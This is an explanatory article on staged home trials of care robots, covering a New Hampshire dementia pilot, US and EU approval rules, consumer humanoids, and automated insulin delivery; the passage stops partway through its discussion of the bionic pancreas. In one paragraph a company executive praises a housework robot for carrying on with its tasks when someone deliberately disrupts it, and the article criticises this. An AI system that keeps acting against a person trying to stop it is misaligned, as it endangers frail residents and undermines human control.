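# Staged Home Trials of Autonomous Systems with Elderly and Disabled Users

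## What a staged trial in the home is

A staged home trial puts an autonomous system, such as a care robot, into a small number of homes under tight limits. The team relaxes the limits or adds homes only when the results so far justify it. The residents are often old, ill or disabled, and for most of the day no engineer or nurse is with them. Researchers run such trials to learn how a system behaves over months in a home, which they cannot learn in a laboratory and should not try to learn by releasing the system to thousands of homes at once.

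*The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support* (O'Brien, 2026), an Associated Press article, describes one such robot in the Durham, New Hampshire, apartment of Brian and Brenda Marquis, who call it Robbie. Several times a day it leaves its charging station, rolls into the living room and prompts Brian, who is 59 and has a brain injury and dementia, to exercise, eat lunch or drink water. If he agrees to exercise, it plays a workout video on its screen. Brenda, his wife and carer, uses a motorised wheelchair. The robot is a Stretch 4, which the California company Hello Robot sells for nearly $30,000, though individuals cannot yet buy one, according to the company's *Stretch Assist* page. A University of New Hampshire laboratory led by the computer scientist Momotaz Begum runs the pilot, with funding from the National Institute on Aging.

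The couple keep Robbie's care protocol on their wall. It covers exercise, meals, medicine, an evening routine, and washing prompts that start only after Brian has entered the bathroom. Somebody had to decide each of those things, including whether a machine should detect that Brian is in the bathroom, and with which sensors. Other decisions aren't on the wall, such as what happens if he ignores a medicine reminder or stumbles during the workout, who hears about it, and how soon. Somebody must also decide who may change the software, whether the couple are told, and what they will do when the trial is over.

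Brenda used to order groceries online because she was afraid to leave her husband for long. Now she goes to the shop, or to a mahjong game, and leaves him with Robbie. This is a benefit, perhaps the main one, but it also changes the risk substantially even though the software is the same, because for a few hours no one else is in the apartment to notice if something goes wrong. Staging is a way to make such changes deliberately.

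### The basic terms

A stage is a period of a trial with fixed limits on tasks, places, hours, number of homes and supervision. A system's operating limits are the tasks it may do and the places and conditions in which it may do them. Staged deployment is release through a series of stages, each wider than the one before. A gate is the decision to move from one stage to the next, based on criteria written beforehand. An invented gate for Robbie might require thirty days with Brenda at home, every medicine prompt delivered and no collision with her wheelchair before Brian spends an hour alone with the robot. The criteria are written beforehand because a research team that has put months into a household, and a household that likes its robot, will both find reasons to carry on.

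The New Hampshire project was planned in stages from the start. The NIH grant abstract, *Effectiveness and adoption of a Smart home-based social assistive robot* (2022), described a laboratory model, then a home pilot with eight pairs, each a person with Alzheimer's disease and a caregiver, then an 18-month randomised trial with 60 pairs, half of whom would have the robot. *UNH's Dementia Care Robot Project Enters Home Testing* (Sanborn, 2025) reported a smaller pilot, with five families for about six months each, and the randomised trial still to come.

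Exposure is the amount of use over which researchers count harm, in units such as robot-hours, participant-days or miles. The participant is the person whose care or daily life involves the system on trial; others in the home are household members, carers or visitors. The pilot, with five families for six months, comes to roughly 900 participant-days, while thirty robot homes for the full 18 months would come to about 16,000. A single fall would therefore mean a rate about 18 times higher in the pilot than in the larger trial.

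The choice of unit can also hide gaps in the evidence. Suppose a man is alone with his robot for three hours a week. Six months gives about 180 participant-days but fewer than 80 hours alone, the hours when a fall could go unnoticed. A rate per participant-day would make it seem that the trial had collected much more evidence about those hours than it had.

An adverse event is any harm to a participant during the trial, whether or not the system caused it, because nobody can be sure of the cause on the day it happens. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not.

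Rollback means returning a system to an earlier version whose behaviour is known. It differs from a fallback state, which is the condition a system enters when it cannot continue safely, such as standing still or handing over to a person. A robot can enter a fallback state in seconds without the developer's involvement, whereas someone has to decide to roll back its software. Rollback also restores only the software. If Brenda has got used to going out, returning Robbie to an older version won't change that.

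### How a system can change during a trial

A learning system is one whose behaviour changes with data, either continuously in the home or through updates from its developer. The term includes quite different systems, and a safeguard that works for one can fail completely for another.

A prompt from the New Hampshire project illustrates the differences. Downs's *Novel Socially Assistive Robot for Alzheimer's and Dementia Home Care* describes a system that treats standing at the microwave for a set number of seconds as a sign of confusion. The robot then drives over and shows the person a customised video on how to use the microwave. Suppose the delay is 40 seconds and somebody wants to find a better one.

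The robot could adapt within one home by adjusting the delay itself, based on how often this man needs help. After a month, his robot might wait 25 seconds and a neighbour's 60. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* that such personalisation should be transparent and reversible, with controls to reset, pause or review it. It complicates a trial because no two homes then run quite the same system, so ten homes without incident are weaker evidence about the eleventh than they seem. The change is also gradual, so there may be no moment at which anyone decides to accept it.

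Alternatively, the laboratory could gather data from all the homes, train a new model and send it to every robot. Such an update has a date and a version number, and engineers can test it before it goes out, but a mistake in it can reach every home on the same night. Begum's team hopes to pool experience more loosely. According to Sanborn, the team currently adapts its AI framework to each participant by hand and wants to build a database of care services that would meet most families' needs.

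The robot could instead run a fixed language model with a written instruction to offer help whenever the man seems confused. Strictly speaking, this system does not learn, but changing one sentence of the instruction changes its behaviour, and so can anything the participant says. Mahmood and Huang (2024), in *From Our Lab to Their Homes*, placed Amazon's Alexa voice assistant with 15 older adults for four weeks and added ChatGPT for the last two. In one exercise, they gave participants printed symptoms to describe to the assistant. Many conversations drifted to the participants' own health problems, so the model was answering questions the researchers had not planned for.

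When the model is fixed, it is sensible to treat its instructions as part of the version and to log, test and restore them along with everything else. If the model runs on a supplier's servers, the supplier may also replace it, which is an update to the system on trial even if the team didn't choose it.

Real systems mix these. In its guidance on planned changes to AI devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks makers to specify whether a change is automatic or manual and whether it is global or local, according to a summary by the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). These distinctions are useful here because they show whether a person approves a change before it takes effect and how many homes it reaches.

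### Why a home is a different test site

In a laboratory, researchers choose the furniture, the lighting and often the people. *Assist-As-Needed* (2025), on a robot that helps people with dementia manage their medication, reports results from healthy adults and dementia-care stakeholders. That is a reasonable first step, but it can't show how a person with dementia will use the robot at home. People also behave differently at home. Mahmood and Huang found that older adults approached tasks differently there, even with an experimenter in the room, and recorded one participant calling the assistant "a circular idiot" and others telling it that they loved it.

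A care home looks like a convenient halfway house. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compare the two settings on five points, condensed here:

| | Care home | Private home |
|---|---|---|
| People present | Staff on scheduled rounds, with set ways to escalate a problem | Family, visiting carers or community services, often with long gaps between visits |
| Rules | Aged care regulation, clinical governance, audits | Consumer, tenancy, privacy and safety law; record-keeping varies by household |
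| Layout | Repeated room types, though furniture moves | Different in every home, and changing over time |
| Technical help | Some IT and maintenance staff; trained carers can reset a device | Remote support, ad hoc local help, or the household itself |
| Mobility aids | Many walkers, wheelchairs and hoists in shared spaces | Less standard equipment, kept in places that change |

The gaps between visits probably matter most. A robot that stalls across a doorway in a care home is a nuisance until the next staff round, but a person who lives alone and cannot step over it could be blocked until the next day. A home system therefore has to fail more safely and raise the alarm by itself, but Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues point out that noise in the home makes both speech recognition and sound-based alerts less reliable. Outside help is not always available either. Downs lists the lack of round-the-clock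 technical support among the New Hampshire study's limitations, and Mahmood and Huang's participants kept contacting the experimenter for help after the study had ended.

Care homes are harder in other respects, with crowded corridors, infection control and evacuation routes to keep clear. Success there doesn't carry over automatically.

Private homes also differ in how much harm a system's failure could do. Sanborn describes one New Hampshire household where the robot reminds a man to go for a walk with his wife when the temperature passes 65°F (18°C). Another household needed an alert because the husband, who was recovering from a hip fracture, sometimes tried to get out of bed at night. A missed alert could lead to a second fracture, a much more serious harm than a missed walk. Each stage therefore needs a limit on tasks as well as on the number of homes, because a limit on homes alone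 would not distinguish between these two cases.

### What makes a participant vulnerable

When designing a trial, it helps to ask exactly what could go worse for a particular person than for someone else. This helps more than describing all old people, disabled people or people with dementia as vulnerable, as is common.

Frailty makes accidents more serious, so a bump that would bruise one person breaks another's hip. Dependence on the system makes switching it off hazardous too, for example when a man takes his tablets only because a robot reminds him. Dependence on a carer makes it harder to refuse a robot that the carer wants. Reduced capacity affects consent. Capacity is the ability to understand, retain and weigh information about a particular decision and to communicate a choice. Some people also have difficulty reporting harm. A safety record that relies on complaints will miss a fall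 that someone has forgotten by the evening, or harm to someone who cannot speak.

Physical disability and impaired decision-making capacity often occur separately. Henry Evans, who leads a nonprofit called Robots for Humanity, learned to steer a Stretch robot at home with small head movements, and by the end of its stay was using it to feed himself and scratch his head, according to the University of Illinois' *Home is where the robot is*. Someone in that position may depend on other people for nearly everything physical and still be fully capable of making decisions. He needs a stop control that works when the head tracker fails, but he doesn't need a relative to decide for him. A physically strong person in the later stages of dementia may be able to walk away from a robot but unable to remember that it has a camera.

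A diagnosis doesn't settle whether someone has capacity either, because capacity is specific to each decision. One participant in the New Hampshire pilots first wanted a daily reminder to wear suitable shoes for his walk, but later found it intrusive and told the researchers that he already knew he could do this. He could judge whether he wanted the reminder, even though he may have found other things difficult.

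Carers can be vulnerable too. Brenda Marquis has disabilities of her own, and Downs suggests that future research should examine whether the robot could watch for decline in the carer. If a trial relies on the carer as its safety observer, its planners need to check whether the carer can reach the robot, will notice a problem, and will be at home.

### Where the methods come from

Medical device trials test whether a device is safe and effective for a stated use. The central one is the pivotal study, and FDA's *Design Considerations for Pivotal Clinical Investigations for Medical Devices* (2013) leaves rare adverse events and long-term effectiveness largely to studies after the device is on sale. Investigators watch the participants, while an ethics board and, for riskier devices, a regulator oversee the investigators. The aim is to prevent companies from exposing people to unreasonable risk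 and from selling devices on thin evidence. Staging is already part of this practice. FDA (2014) describes approving a trial for only some of its planned participants while the company answers open questions, so that fewer people bear the risk. Conventional device trials are an awkward fit for autonomous systems because they are designed for devices that stay much the same from beginning to end.

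Driverless car pilots test whether a vehicle can drive itself within stated operating limits (its "operational design domain"). Companies usually begin with a trained driver at the wheel, then remove the driver and keep staff on call remotely. Each company monitors its own fleet, while public authorities issue permits and collect crash reports. The main risk is a crash, including one that injures a pedestrian or another driver who never agreed to take part. A visitor to the Marquis apartment is in something like the pedestrian's position. Companies often update the software during these pilots, which makes the pilots a closer match for learning systems than most device trials are.

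Assistive robot studies test whether people can use a robot, want it around and get any help from it. The research team monitors the trial, often through the carer. An ethics board reviews the plan beforehand, as the university's board did in New Hampshire, to prevent researchers from involving people without their informed consent or putting them at undue risk. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* describes some earlier dementia studies in which a remote operator monitored the whole interaction. Home trials give researchers the most direct experience of using robots in homes, but they are small. *Applications of artificial intelligence in dementia research* describes a home robot that five couples tried over two days. More recently, in *Co-STAR*, a robot led therapy sessions on its own for a week in the homes of nine people with dementia (Akinrintoyo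 and Salomons, 2026). That is 63 participant-days, too few to learn much about a harm that happens to each participant once a year.

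## Who must approve a trial before it enters a home

Whether a home trial needs approval can depend on how the maker describes the robot, even when the hardware, software and user are the same. For example, a wheeled robot with one arm might bring a woman a glass of water and her tablets every evening. If its maker sells it to help manage Parkinson's disease, it is a medical device in both the United States and the European Union, and a trial needs approval before it starts. If the maker describes it as a machine for carrying things around the house, European machinery law may apply instead. If the maker describes it as a gadget that fetches drinks, it is a consumer product, and usually nobody outside the company has to approve its use around her.

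The US and the EU both define a medical device by its intended purpose, which regulators infer mainly from labels, advertising and the maker's own statements. In the US, a device must be intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. The EU definition also includes compensating for an injury or disability, so a robotic arm that feeds a paralysed man clearly qualifies. The FDA also regulates wheelchairs and many eating aids as devices, so the two definitions differ less in practice than in wording. Robots that provide reminders or companionship are harder to classify. A robot that tells any owner to drink more water is probably a wellness product, but claiming that the same reminders slow dementia is a medical claim, so makers can often avoid review by claiming less.

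### The American rules

To test an unapproved medical device on people in the United States, a company or university generally needs an investigational device exemption (IDE). The IDE exempts the device from the rule that FDA must clear or approve a device before anyone ships it.

The procedure depends on whether the device poses a significant risk. A device does if it could seriously endanger a participant's health, safety or welfare and is also an implant, supports life, or is substantially important for diagnosing or treating disease. Any other device that could cause serious harm also counts, and a home robot is most likely to qualify under this last category. The sponsor, the company or university responsible for the study, first decides whether the risk is significant. An ethics board, called an institutional review board in US law, can disagree, and the FDA makes the final decision.

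The case of the New Hampshire husband with the hip fracture shows why it can be difficult to decide whether a trial poses a significant risk. A robot that lifted him out of bed could drop him, which is a significant risk on almost any reading. An alert that tells his wife he is getting up cannot injure him directly, but if she sleeps more soundly because of it, a missed alert could lead to a fall. Under FDA's guidance, boards must judge how the device is used in the particular study, not the device alone, so a board ought to ask who else will be awake when the alert is in use.

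For a significant-risk study, the sponsor sends FDA its earlier test results, a plan, a risk analysis and its arrangements for monitoring. The study may begin 30 days after FDA receives the application if FDA has not objected and an ethics board has approved. If the risk is not significant, the board's approval is enough, and FDA may never hear of the study. The sponsor must still obtain consent, monitor the study and report problems. Some tests are exempt altogether, including consumer preference tests that put nobody at risk and aren't meant to measure safety or effectiveness.

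Under an IDE, the sponsor also may not promote the device as safe or effective, or charge participants more than it needs to recover its costs.

The Common Rule, the main US policy on research with human participants, covers research that participating federal agencies conduct or fund, whatever the robot is for. The New Hampshire team has a federal grant, so it needs ethics review even if its robot is not a medical device. The review board must have at least five members, including one without a scientific background and one from outside the institution. It can approve a study only if the researchers have minimised the risks, the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits, and people who are vulnerable to pressure have extra safeguards. FDA has parallel rules for device studies, which apply regardless of who funds the study.

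None of these rules covers a test of a robot with no medical purpose if the company pays for it and does not involve a university or hospital that reviews all its research. Such a test may not even count as research, because the Common Rule defines research as systematic work designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge, and a company can argue that it only wants to improve its own robot. It could then lend housework robots to a hundred people over 80 without showing anyone a plan. Some states narrow the gap. Maryland, for example, applies the federal standard to all research on people regardless of funding, though a company there could still argue that its test is not research.

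The robot's radio needs federal authorisation, but that concerns interference. The Consumer Product Safety Commission does not approve products before sale, but it requires companies to report serious hazards within 24 hours of learning of them, and it can seek recalls. A company may also have to pay damages if its robot injures someone. Reporting duties, recalls and liability give companies a reason to be careful, but they apply mostly after someone has been hurt.

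### Article 60 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because their use is listed in Annex III, which includes hiring and emotion recognition. A companion robot that inferred sadness from a woman's face would fall under that list. A system is also high-risk if it is a product covered by the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the relevant law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale.

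Article 60 of the EU AI Act allows companies to test high-risk systems on real people before completing that assessment. The company must write a plan setting out the test's objectives, methods, places, participants, length and monitoring, and submit it to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the test counts as approved, except in countries whose law does not allow tacit approval.

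The 30-day period resembles the American rule for significant-risk devices, but an American study also needs approval from an ethics board. Article 60 adds no ethical review beyond what other EU or national law already requires. In a country that doesn't require one for this kind of test, a robot could enter people's homes under a plan that nobody outside the company had read, if the authority was too overworked to review it in time.

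The company must also register the test in an EU database. By default, only the authorities and the European Commission can see the entry, so an inspector can use it to trace a test, but a family can't use it to check a robot they've been offered. The company must be established in the EU or appoint a legal representative there. It may send test data outside the EU only with the safeguards that EU law requires. This matters for teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely, because an operator in another country sees everything the robot's cameras capture.

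A test may last only as long as necessary, up to six months. The company can extend it for six more by notifying the authority beforehand and explaining why, and Article 60 does not require it to wait for permission. Twelve months is short for home research. The New Hampshire team's planned 18-month trial could not run under the article, and a participant who stops cooking because the robot helps may take more than a year to lose the skill. In a regulatory sandbox, where an authority supervises development and testing under an agreed plan, the authority may waive both the time limit and the condition on vulnerable groups.

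That condition requires participants who are vulnerable because of their age or disability to be "appropriately protected", but doesn't explain what would be appropriate. One authority might insist on a carer in the next room, while another might accept a telephone number. Nearly every participant in a trial of care robots is vulnerable on one of these grounds, so most of the protection depends on how an official interprets that phrase.

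People with suitable qualifications, training and authority must oversee the test for the company and for any partner, such as a home care agency. The company and the partner must agree in writing who is responsible for what. The overseers don't have to be in the home. An engineer who watches ten robots on a screen might well meet the oversight requirement, but her oversight is only effective if she can get somebody to the home quickly.

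The article also requires that participants give informed consent, which they can withdraw, and that people can reverse or disregard the system's outputs. Authorities can inspect tests unannounced. Companies must report serious incidents, suspend a test if they cannot reduce the danger, and pay for damage under ordinary liability law.

### What changed in 2026

Until July 2026, Article 60 covered only the uses in Annex III. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended it to the products in Section A of Annex I, which include medical devices, so a company can now use Article 60 to test the AI in a rehabilitation robot. Some online copies of the article still show the old wording.

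The same regulation moved machinery from Section A to Section B, which already contained cars and aircraft. Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to Section B products. Instead, each sector's own law is supposed to include the Act's requirements, and the Commission must add such requirements to machinery law so that they apply by 2 August 2028.

The move took machines outside Article 60, so legislators added Article 60a to the EU AI Act for Section B products. Under it, each member state may choose whether to allow tests in real-world conditions, so a company might be able to test a carrying robot in one country but not across the border. A state that wants to allow tests must adopt a framework and notify the Commission before using it. The company and the national authority must agree on a testing plan, so the authority's silence does not count as approval. The framework must include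 Article 60's rules on duration, vulnerable participants, oversight and consent, but Article 60a does not carry over the duty to register the test or the condition that outputs be reversible.

It isn't always obvious which law covers a home robot. EU machinery law excludes electrical household appliances that electrical safety or radio law already covers, and a maker could argue that a housework robot is an appliance, like a robot vacuum cleaner. A Wi-Fi connection alone doesn't make a robot high-risk, because the European Union's amendment excludes products that need outside assessment only because of risks such as radio interference. Software used solely for convenience does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone. The classification of a robot that carries hot soup to a person with poor balance could depend on that exception.

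If a robot is not high-risk, neither article applies to it. General product safety law still applies, even if the company lends the robots for free, because EU product law treats a free commercial supply much like a sale. Under that safety law, the company must supply a safe product, but nobody has to approve the test first.

Article 60, which covers real-world testing, became applicable on 2 August 2026 for both Annex III systems and Section A products, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*, an entry in a database of technology regulation. The duties on high-risk systems, such as risk management and human oversight, start later, on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for products.

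Until August 2028, a company that wants to test the AI in a medical robot is expected to get a plan approved, while a company that skips the test and sells the robot has no high-risk duties under the AI Act, although it must still comply with medical device law. There is also some doubt about what Article 60 covers until then, because the rule that classifies AI in products as high-risk has also been postponed. Robot models already on sale when the duties begin will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. Companies and regulators will probably disagree about when that has happened to a robot that receives new software every month.

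### How medical device trials compare

For a medical device, Article 60 adds to the existing rules. The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation has its own procedure for clinical investigations, which are studies that test a device's safety or performance on people. The sponsor applies to the national device authority, and an ethics committee can block the study. For invasive or high-risk devices, the sponsor must wait for the authority's decision, which should come within 45 days of the authority validating the application. For most devices that stay outside the body, the sponsor can start once the authority has validated the application, unless national law is stricter or the ethics committee objects. Most home robots would be in that group, so the ethics committee is likely to be the main check.

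| | Medical device investigation | Article 60 | Article 60a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Medical devices | High-risk AI in Annex III uses or Section A products | High-risk AI in Section B products, including machinery |
| Who decides | Device authority and ethics committee | Market surveillance authority | Authority under a national framework, if the country has one |
| If the authority is silent | Higher-risk devices must wait | Approved after 30 days, unless national law rules this out | No approval, because both sides must agree a plan |
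| Time limit | None fixed | Six months, plus six | Six months, plus six |
| Public information | Report and plain-language summary | Registration, normally hidden from the public | No registration duty in the article |

Participants are generally better off under the device rules. Those rules specify when a study may include someone who cannot consent, while Article 60 requires only appropriate protection. They also require a system for compensating people who are harmed, such as insurance, whereas under Article 60 an injured person has to rely on ordinary liability law. And they have no six-month limit, so a study can last long enough to detect harms that develop slowly. But the device rules were written with fairly stable devices in mind, and a sponsor has to notify the authorities of substantial changes and usually wait several weeks before making them. That would be slow for a robot whose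 developer wants to update it every two weeks.

### Humanoid robots in ordinary homes

While legislators were settling these rules, several companies began offering robots to households without a medical trial. The best-known is NEO, a humanoid from the US-Norwegian company 1X. In July, *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (Mielnik, 2026) reported that NEO was due in American homes at the end of 2026, for $20,000 or $499 a month after a $200 deposit, and that remote operators would control it at first. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) judged the same month that NEO still needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores.

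In September, China Daily's *Robotics companies eye homes as potential market* (2026) reported that 1X had opened reservations. By 25 October, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) reported that 1X's NEO was already on sale and was controlled by an operator in a virtual-reality headset. These reports are good evidence that people can buy the robot, but they do not show how many customers have one at home or how much of the work it does without an operator.

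The approvals NEO needs depend on its intended purpose. 1X sells it as a household helper, so in the United States it would need neither an investigational device exemption (IDE) nor ethics review, provided that the company makes no medical claims and uses no federal research money. This applies whatever the buyer's age. If a daughter buys one for her father, who has dementia, no rule requires anyone to ask whether he should be alone with it. Under an IDE, 1X could not charge participants a price that included a profit.

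In early June, People's Daily Online's *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (2026) reported that GigaAI, a Chinese company, planned to send 100 of its SeeLight S1 robots to ordinary households for free trials from the third quarter of the year. More than 2,000 messages had already arrived from people eager to take part. The company said it would select households with a range of family structures, give them guidance and a way to send feedback, and collect data to improve the robot with users' informed consent.

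Accounts of the trial's progress conflict. Shen and Du (2026), in *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials*, wrote that the first 100 robots had entered household testing. But the demonstration they described took place in a model apartment, and the company's co-founder Zhu Zheng told them that trials in real households, including some with elderly residents, would open in the third quarter. A company article in late August, 中华网's *媒体聚焦丨红星美凯龙携手拾光 SeeLight，让通用机器人离“家”更近一步* (2026), reported that the S1 was working in a residential community in Wuhan but did not mention the 100 homes. At most, this shows that some robots were working in one real community by then, but it doesn't confirm that the full trial had begun.

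Neither June report mentions approval from a regulator or an ethics committee. China's trial measures on ethics review, in force since December 2023, cover research with human participants and some highly autonomous systems that pose risks to health or safety. They may well apply to a trial like this one, but it is unclear whether anyone applied them.

A reviewer would have had many questions about safety. Ye Yun, a vice-president of the company, praised the robot to People's Daily Online for working until its tasks are finished, even when someone deliberately disrupts it. That could be dangerous in the home of a frail woman who pushes the arm away because it frightens her. Shen and Du also mention complaints from people who had tried robot housekeeping services, including that a robot sometimes spilled water when grasping a mug, which is a fall hazard on a kitchen floor.

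*149元保洁，机器人先被普通家庭上了一课* (梁, 2026) describes another Chinese service, in which a robot arrives with a human cleaner and an engineer for a three-hour cleaning visit that costs 149 yuan (about $22). X Square Robot, the developer, runs the service with the listings company 58.com. It is a paid service and not a formal trial, but it looks closer to a supervised first stage than selling a robot to a person who lives alone does.

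### Whether the rules should be lighter

Delaying approval also harms people who need help. One couple who wrote to GigaAI, both 75, lived without help and struggled with cooking and cleaning. They hoped a robot would do the chores, remind them to take their medication and chat with them. If a regulator holds up the robot for a year, they will struggle for another year, because no nurse will come instead. Preparing for approval also costs money, which a large company can spread over thousands of robots but a university laboratory with five homes cannot. European legislators accepted a similar argument when they postponed the high-risk duties, because the technical standards were late and companies would have faced much higher costs without them.

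Strict rules for medical claims can also leave people with dementia using robots that nobody has tested with such users. If a claim about dementia requires months of paperwork and a claim about housework requires none, a sensible company will market its robot for housework, even if it expects many of its customers to have dementia.

The official waiting times are fairly short, however, and both an American IDE and an Article 60 plan can clear in 30 days. Most of the work is writing the plan, analysing the risks and collecting earlier test results. A company about to leave a robot alone with a 75-year-old should have done most of that anyway, and if it hasn't, the trial should wait until it has.

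Someone who buys a robot can accept its risks for herself, but not for a visiting carer, and she may have no legal authority to accept them for her husband. A company that sells robots will also learn very little about their safety if it hears of harm only through complaints. This would waste a lot of evidence, since a hundred robots in homes for three months would produce 9,000 robot-days, about ten times the exposure in the New Hampshire pilot.

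Decisions about who needs protection should probably depend on who will be alone with the robot, whether they can get away from it or switch it off, and what happens if it stops working, rather than on the robot's stated purpose. Where these are worrying, the company should have to publish a short plan and have an independent ethics board read it, whether or not the robot is a medical device. A trial of a laundry-folding robot in a household of healthy adults could probably go ahead without these steps.

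## How a trial moves from the laboratory to unsupervised use

A trial may begin once it is approved. After that, a team makes most of the safety decisions at the gates, where it chooses whether to give the system more freedom and what kind.

### What a gate fixes

A gate sets limits for the next stage on the system's tasks, where and when it may do them, the number and frailty of participants, the supervision, and how much the system may learn. For a robot that reminds people to take their tablets, a first stage might allow only reminders, in the kitchen and living room, on weekday mornings. It might include five people who can walk without help, each with a carer at home and a daily phone call from the team. The robot might be allowed to move a reminder by up to ten minutes if that seems to work better.

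Relaxing one limit at a time helps the team know where to look if something goes wrong. Suppose one stage of a trial goes well and the team, short of time, relaxes four limits together. Frailer people join, carers may go out, the phone calls become weekly, and the robot may choose its own reminder times. In the second month, two participants miss several days of tablets. Perhaps the new participants can't hear the robot well, carers had been repeating the reminders without mentioning it, or the robot has moved the reminders to a time when people are usually in the shower. Any one of the four changes, or any combination of them, could be responsible. That leaves 15 possibilities, so the team can do little except reverse all four changes and start again.

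Cutting the phone calls also means that the team hears about the missed tablets days later than before. Unlike relaxing the other limits, reducing supervision both adds risk and removes evidence about risk, so a team should probably never do it at the same gate that gives the system more freedom to learn.

Changing one thing at a time is slow. With six limits and two-month stages, relaxing all six once would take a year. A team can save time by making different changes in different homes, such as letting carers go out in half of them and adding a task in the other half. But in a ten-home trial, that leaves only five homes to test each change.

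### From simulated patients to ordinary homes

Automated insulin delivery is the closest medical precedent for an autonomous system at home. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they must take it for life. An automated system combines a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and an algorithm that adjusts the dose, commonly every five minutes. Too little insulin can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, while too much causes low glucose, which can bring on confusion, seizures and falls. Trials usually report time in range, which is the share of the day with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL (3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L), and episodes of severe low glucose, when the person needs someone else's help.

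The first patients were simulated. Kovatchev's *Automated closed-loop control of diabetes* reports that in 2008 the FDA accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova as a substitute for animal trials of these algorithms. It contained 300 virtual patients, divided equally between adults, adolescents and children, and could simulate a day of treatment in under two seconds. Engineers could therefore study faults too rare or too dangerous to try on people. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* lists sensor dropouts, large calibration errors, communication failures and meals the user forgot to enter. A simulator can show that an algorithm is bad much more convincingly than it can show that one is good because, as the review *Diabetes Technology* points out, good performance in simulation does not guarantee good performance in people.

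Between 2008 and 2012, several groups tested their systems on patients in hospital. In most of these studies, patients spent more time in their target glucose range, had fewer lows and had better control overnight than with an ordinary pump. The next trials took place outside hospital, but still with plenty of staff. One team installed a laptop-based system at the bedsides of children at a diabetes camp and later took it to patients' homes, while others housed adults in hotels with staff close by. Some of the early home trials ran only overnight, when glucose is easier to control because people aren't eating or exercising.

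In 2011, the University of Virginia developed the Diabetes Assistant, a smartphone system that let staff follow patients remotely over the web. More than 300 people used it in 20 trials, starting with two-day trials. When the sensor signal failed, the system could return to the patient's usual programmed insulin. This is an unusually good fallback because the patient already knows that treatment, whereas a care robot that stands still leaves its user without help.

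Researchers then removed the remote monitoring. In *Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump*, 36 adults used an automated system for 12 days of ordinary life. To emphasise safety, the team chose a less aggressive version of its earlier algorithm. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant that the team's earlier evidence concerned a somewhat different algorithm. Participants' glucose was in range 69% of the time, against 61% with an ordinary pump and sensor, and below 70 mg/dL 1.6% of the time, against 3.5%.

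Kovatchev dates the move into everyday clinical use to 2017, about nine years after the FDA accepted the simulator.

### What the home trials found

In the longer home trials, participants lived normally and saw staff mainly at scheduled visits, some by video. *Closed-loop insulin delivery in suboptimally controlled type 1 diabetes* reports a 12-week trial, and *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, by Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues, reports a longer one. In *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes*, Russell, Beck and Damiano (2022) tested a pump that works out every dose itself and adapts to its user. Three further trials, ORACL, CamAPS FX and AIDE-T1D, recruited only people over 60 or 65, and each participant tried both the automated system and an ordinary pump with a sensor. Galeano, Mobilia and colleagues (2026)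 review all three in *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes*.

| Trial | Participants | Length | Time in range | Low glucose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Closed-loop insulin delivery in suboptimally controlled type 1 diabetes* | 86 | 12 weeks | 65% automated, 54% comparison | No severe lows |
| Brown and colleagues | 168, aged 14 to 71 | 6 months | 61% to 71% automated, 59% throughout in comparison | No severe lows |
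| Russell and colleagues | 326, aged 6 to 79 | 13 weeks | 51% to 65% automated, 51% to 54% comparison | 10 severe lows among 219 automated users, 3 among 107 others |
| ORACL | 30, aged 60 or over | 4 months on each treatment | 75.2% automated, 69.0% comparison | 3 severe lows during automated treatment |
| CamAPS FX | 37, aged 60 or over | 16 weeks on each treatment | 79.9% automated, 71.4% comparison | All severe lows during comparison treatment |
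| AIDE-T1D | 82, aged 65 to 86 | 12 weeks on each of three treatments | 8.9 points higher with automation | Time below 70 mg/dL was 1.58% automated, 2.57% comparison |

Time in range was consistently higher than with the comparison treatment, by roughly 6 to 11 percentage points. An 11-point gain is about two and a half extra hours a day at a healthy glucose level.

The evidence on severe lows is much weaker because there were so few of them. In the trial by Russell and colleagues, the rate was 17.7 per 100 participant-years with the bionic pancreas and 10.8 without it, and the difference was not statistically significant. There were ten events with the device and three without it. By a rough calculation, given the group sizes, the true rate with the device could be anywhere from less than half the comparison rate to about nine times as high. The trial showed that the device kept glucose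 at healthier levels overall, but not whether it made severe lows, the most dangerous outcome, more or less common.

Rates from different trials can also look more different than they are. *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes* reports 1.82 severe lows per 100 patient-years with automation in a six-month trial of 252 people. That is about a tenth of the bionic pancreas rate, but in a trial of this size it amounts to roughly one event.

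Some of the failures had little to do with the algorithm. In the 12-week trial, one person using the automated system developed ketoacidosis because the infusion set, the tubing that carries insulin under the skin, had failed. Years of testing algorithms on virtual patients would not have prevented this. Home robots can probably fail in similar ways, through their wheels, chargers or Wi-Fi.

### A pump that learns

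The bionic pancreas has a great deal of autonomy for a device that can cause a seizure. It starts with only the user's body weight and continually adapts its dosing to that person's needs. Users tell it whether a meal is usual, larger or smaller, without counting carbohydrates, and they cannot change the dose.

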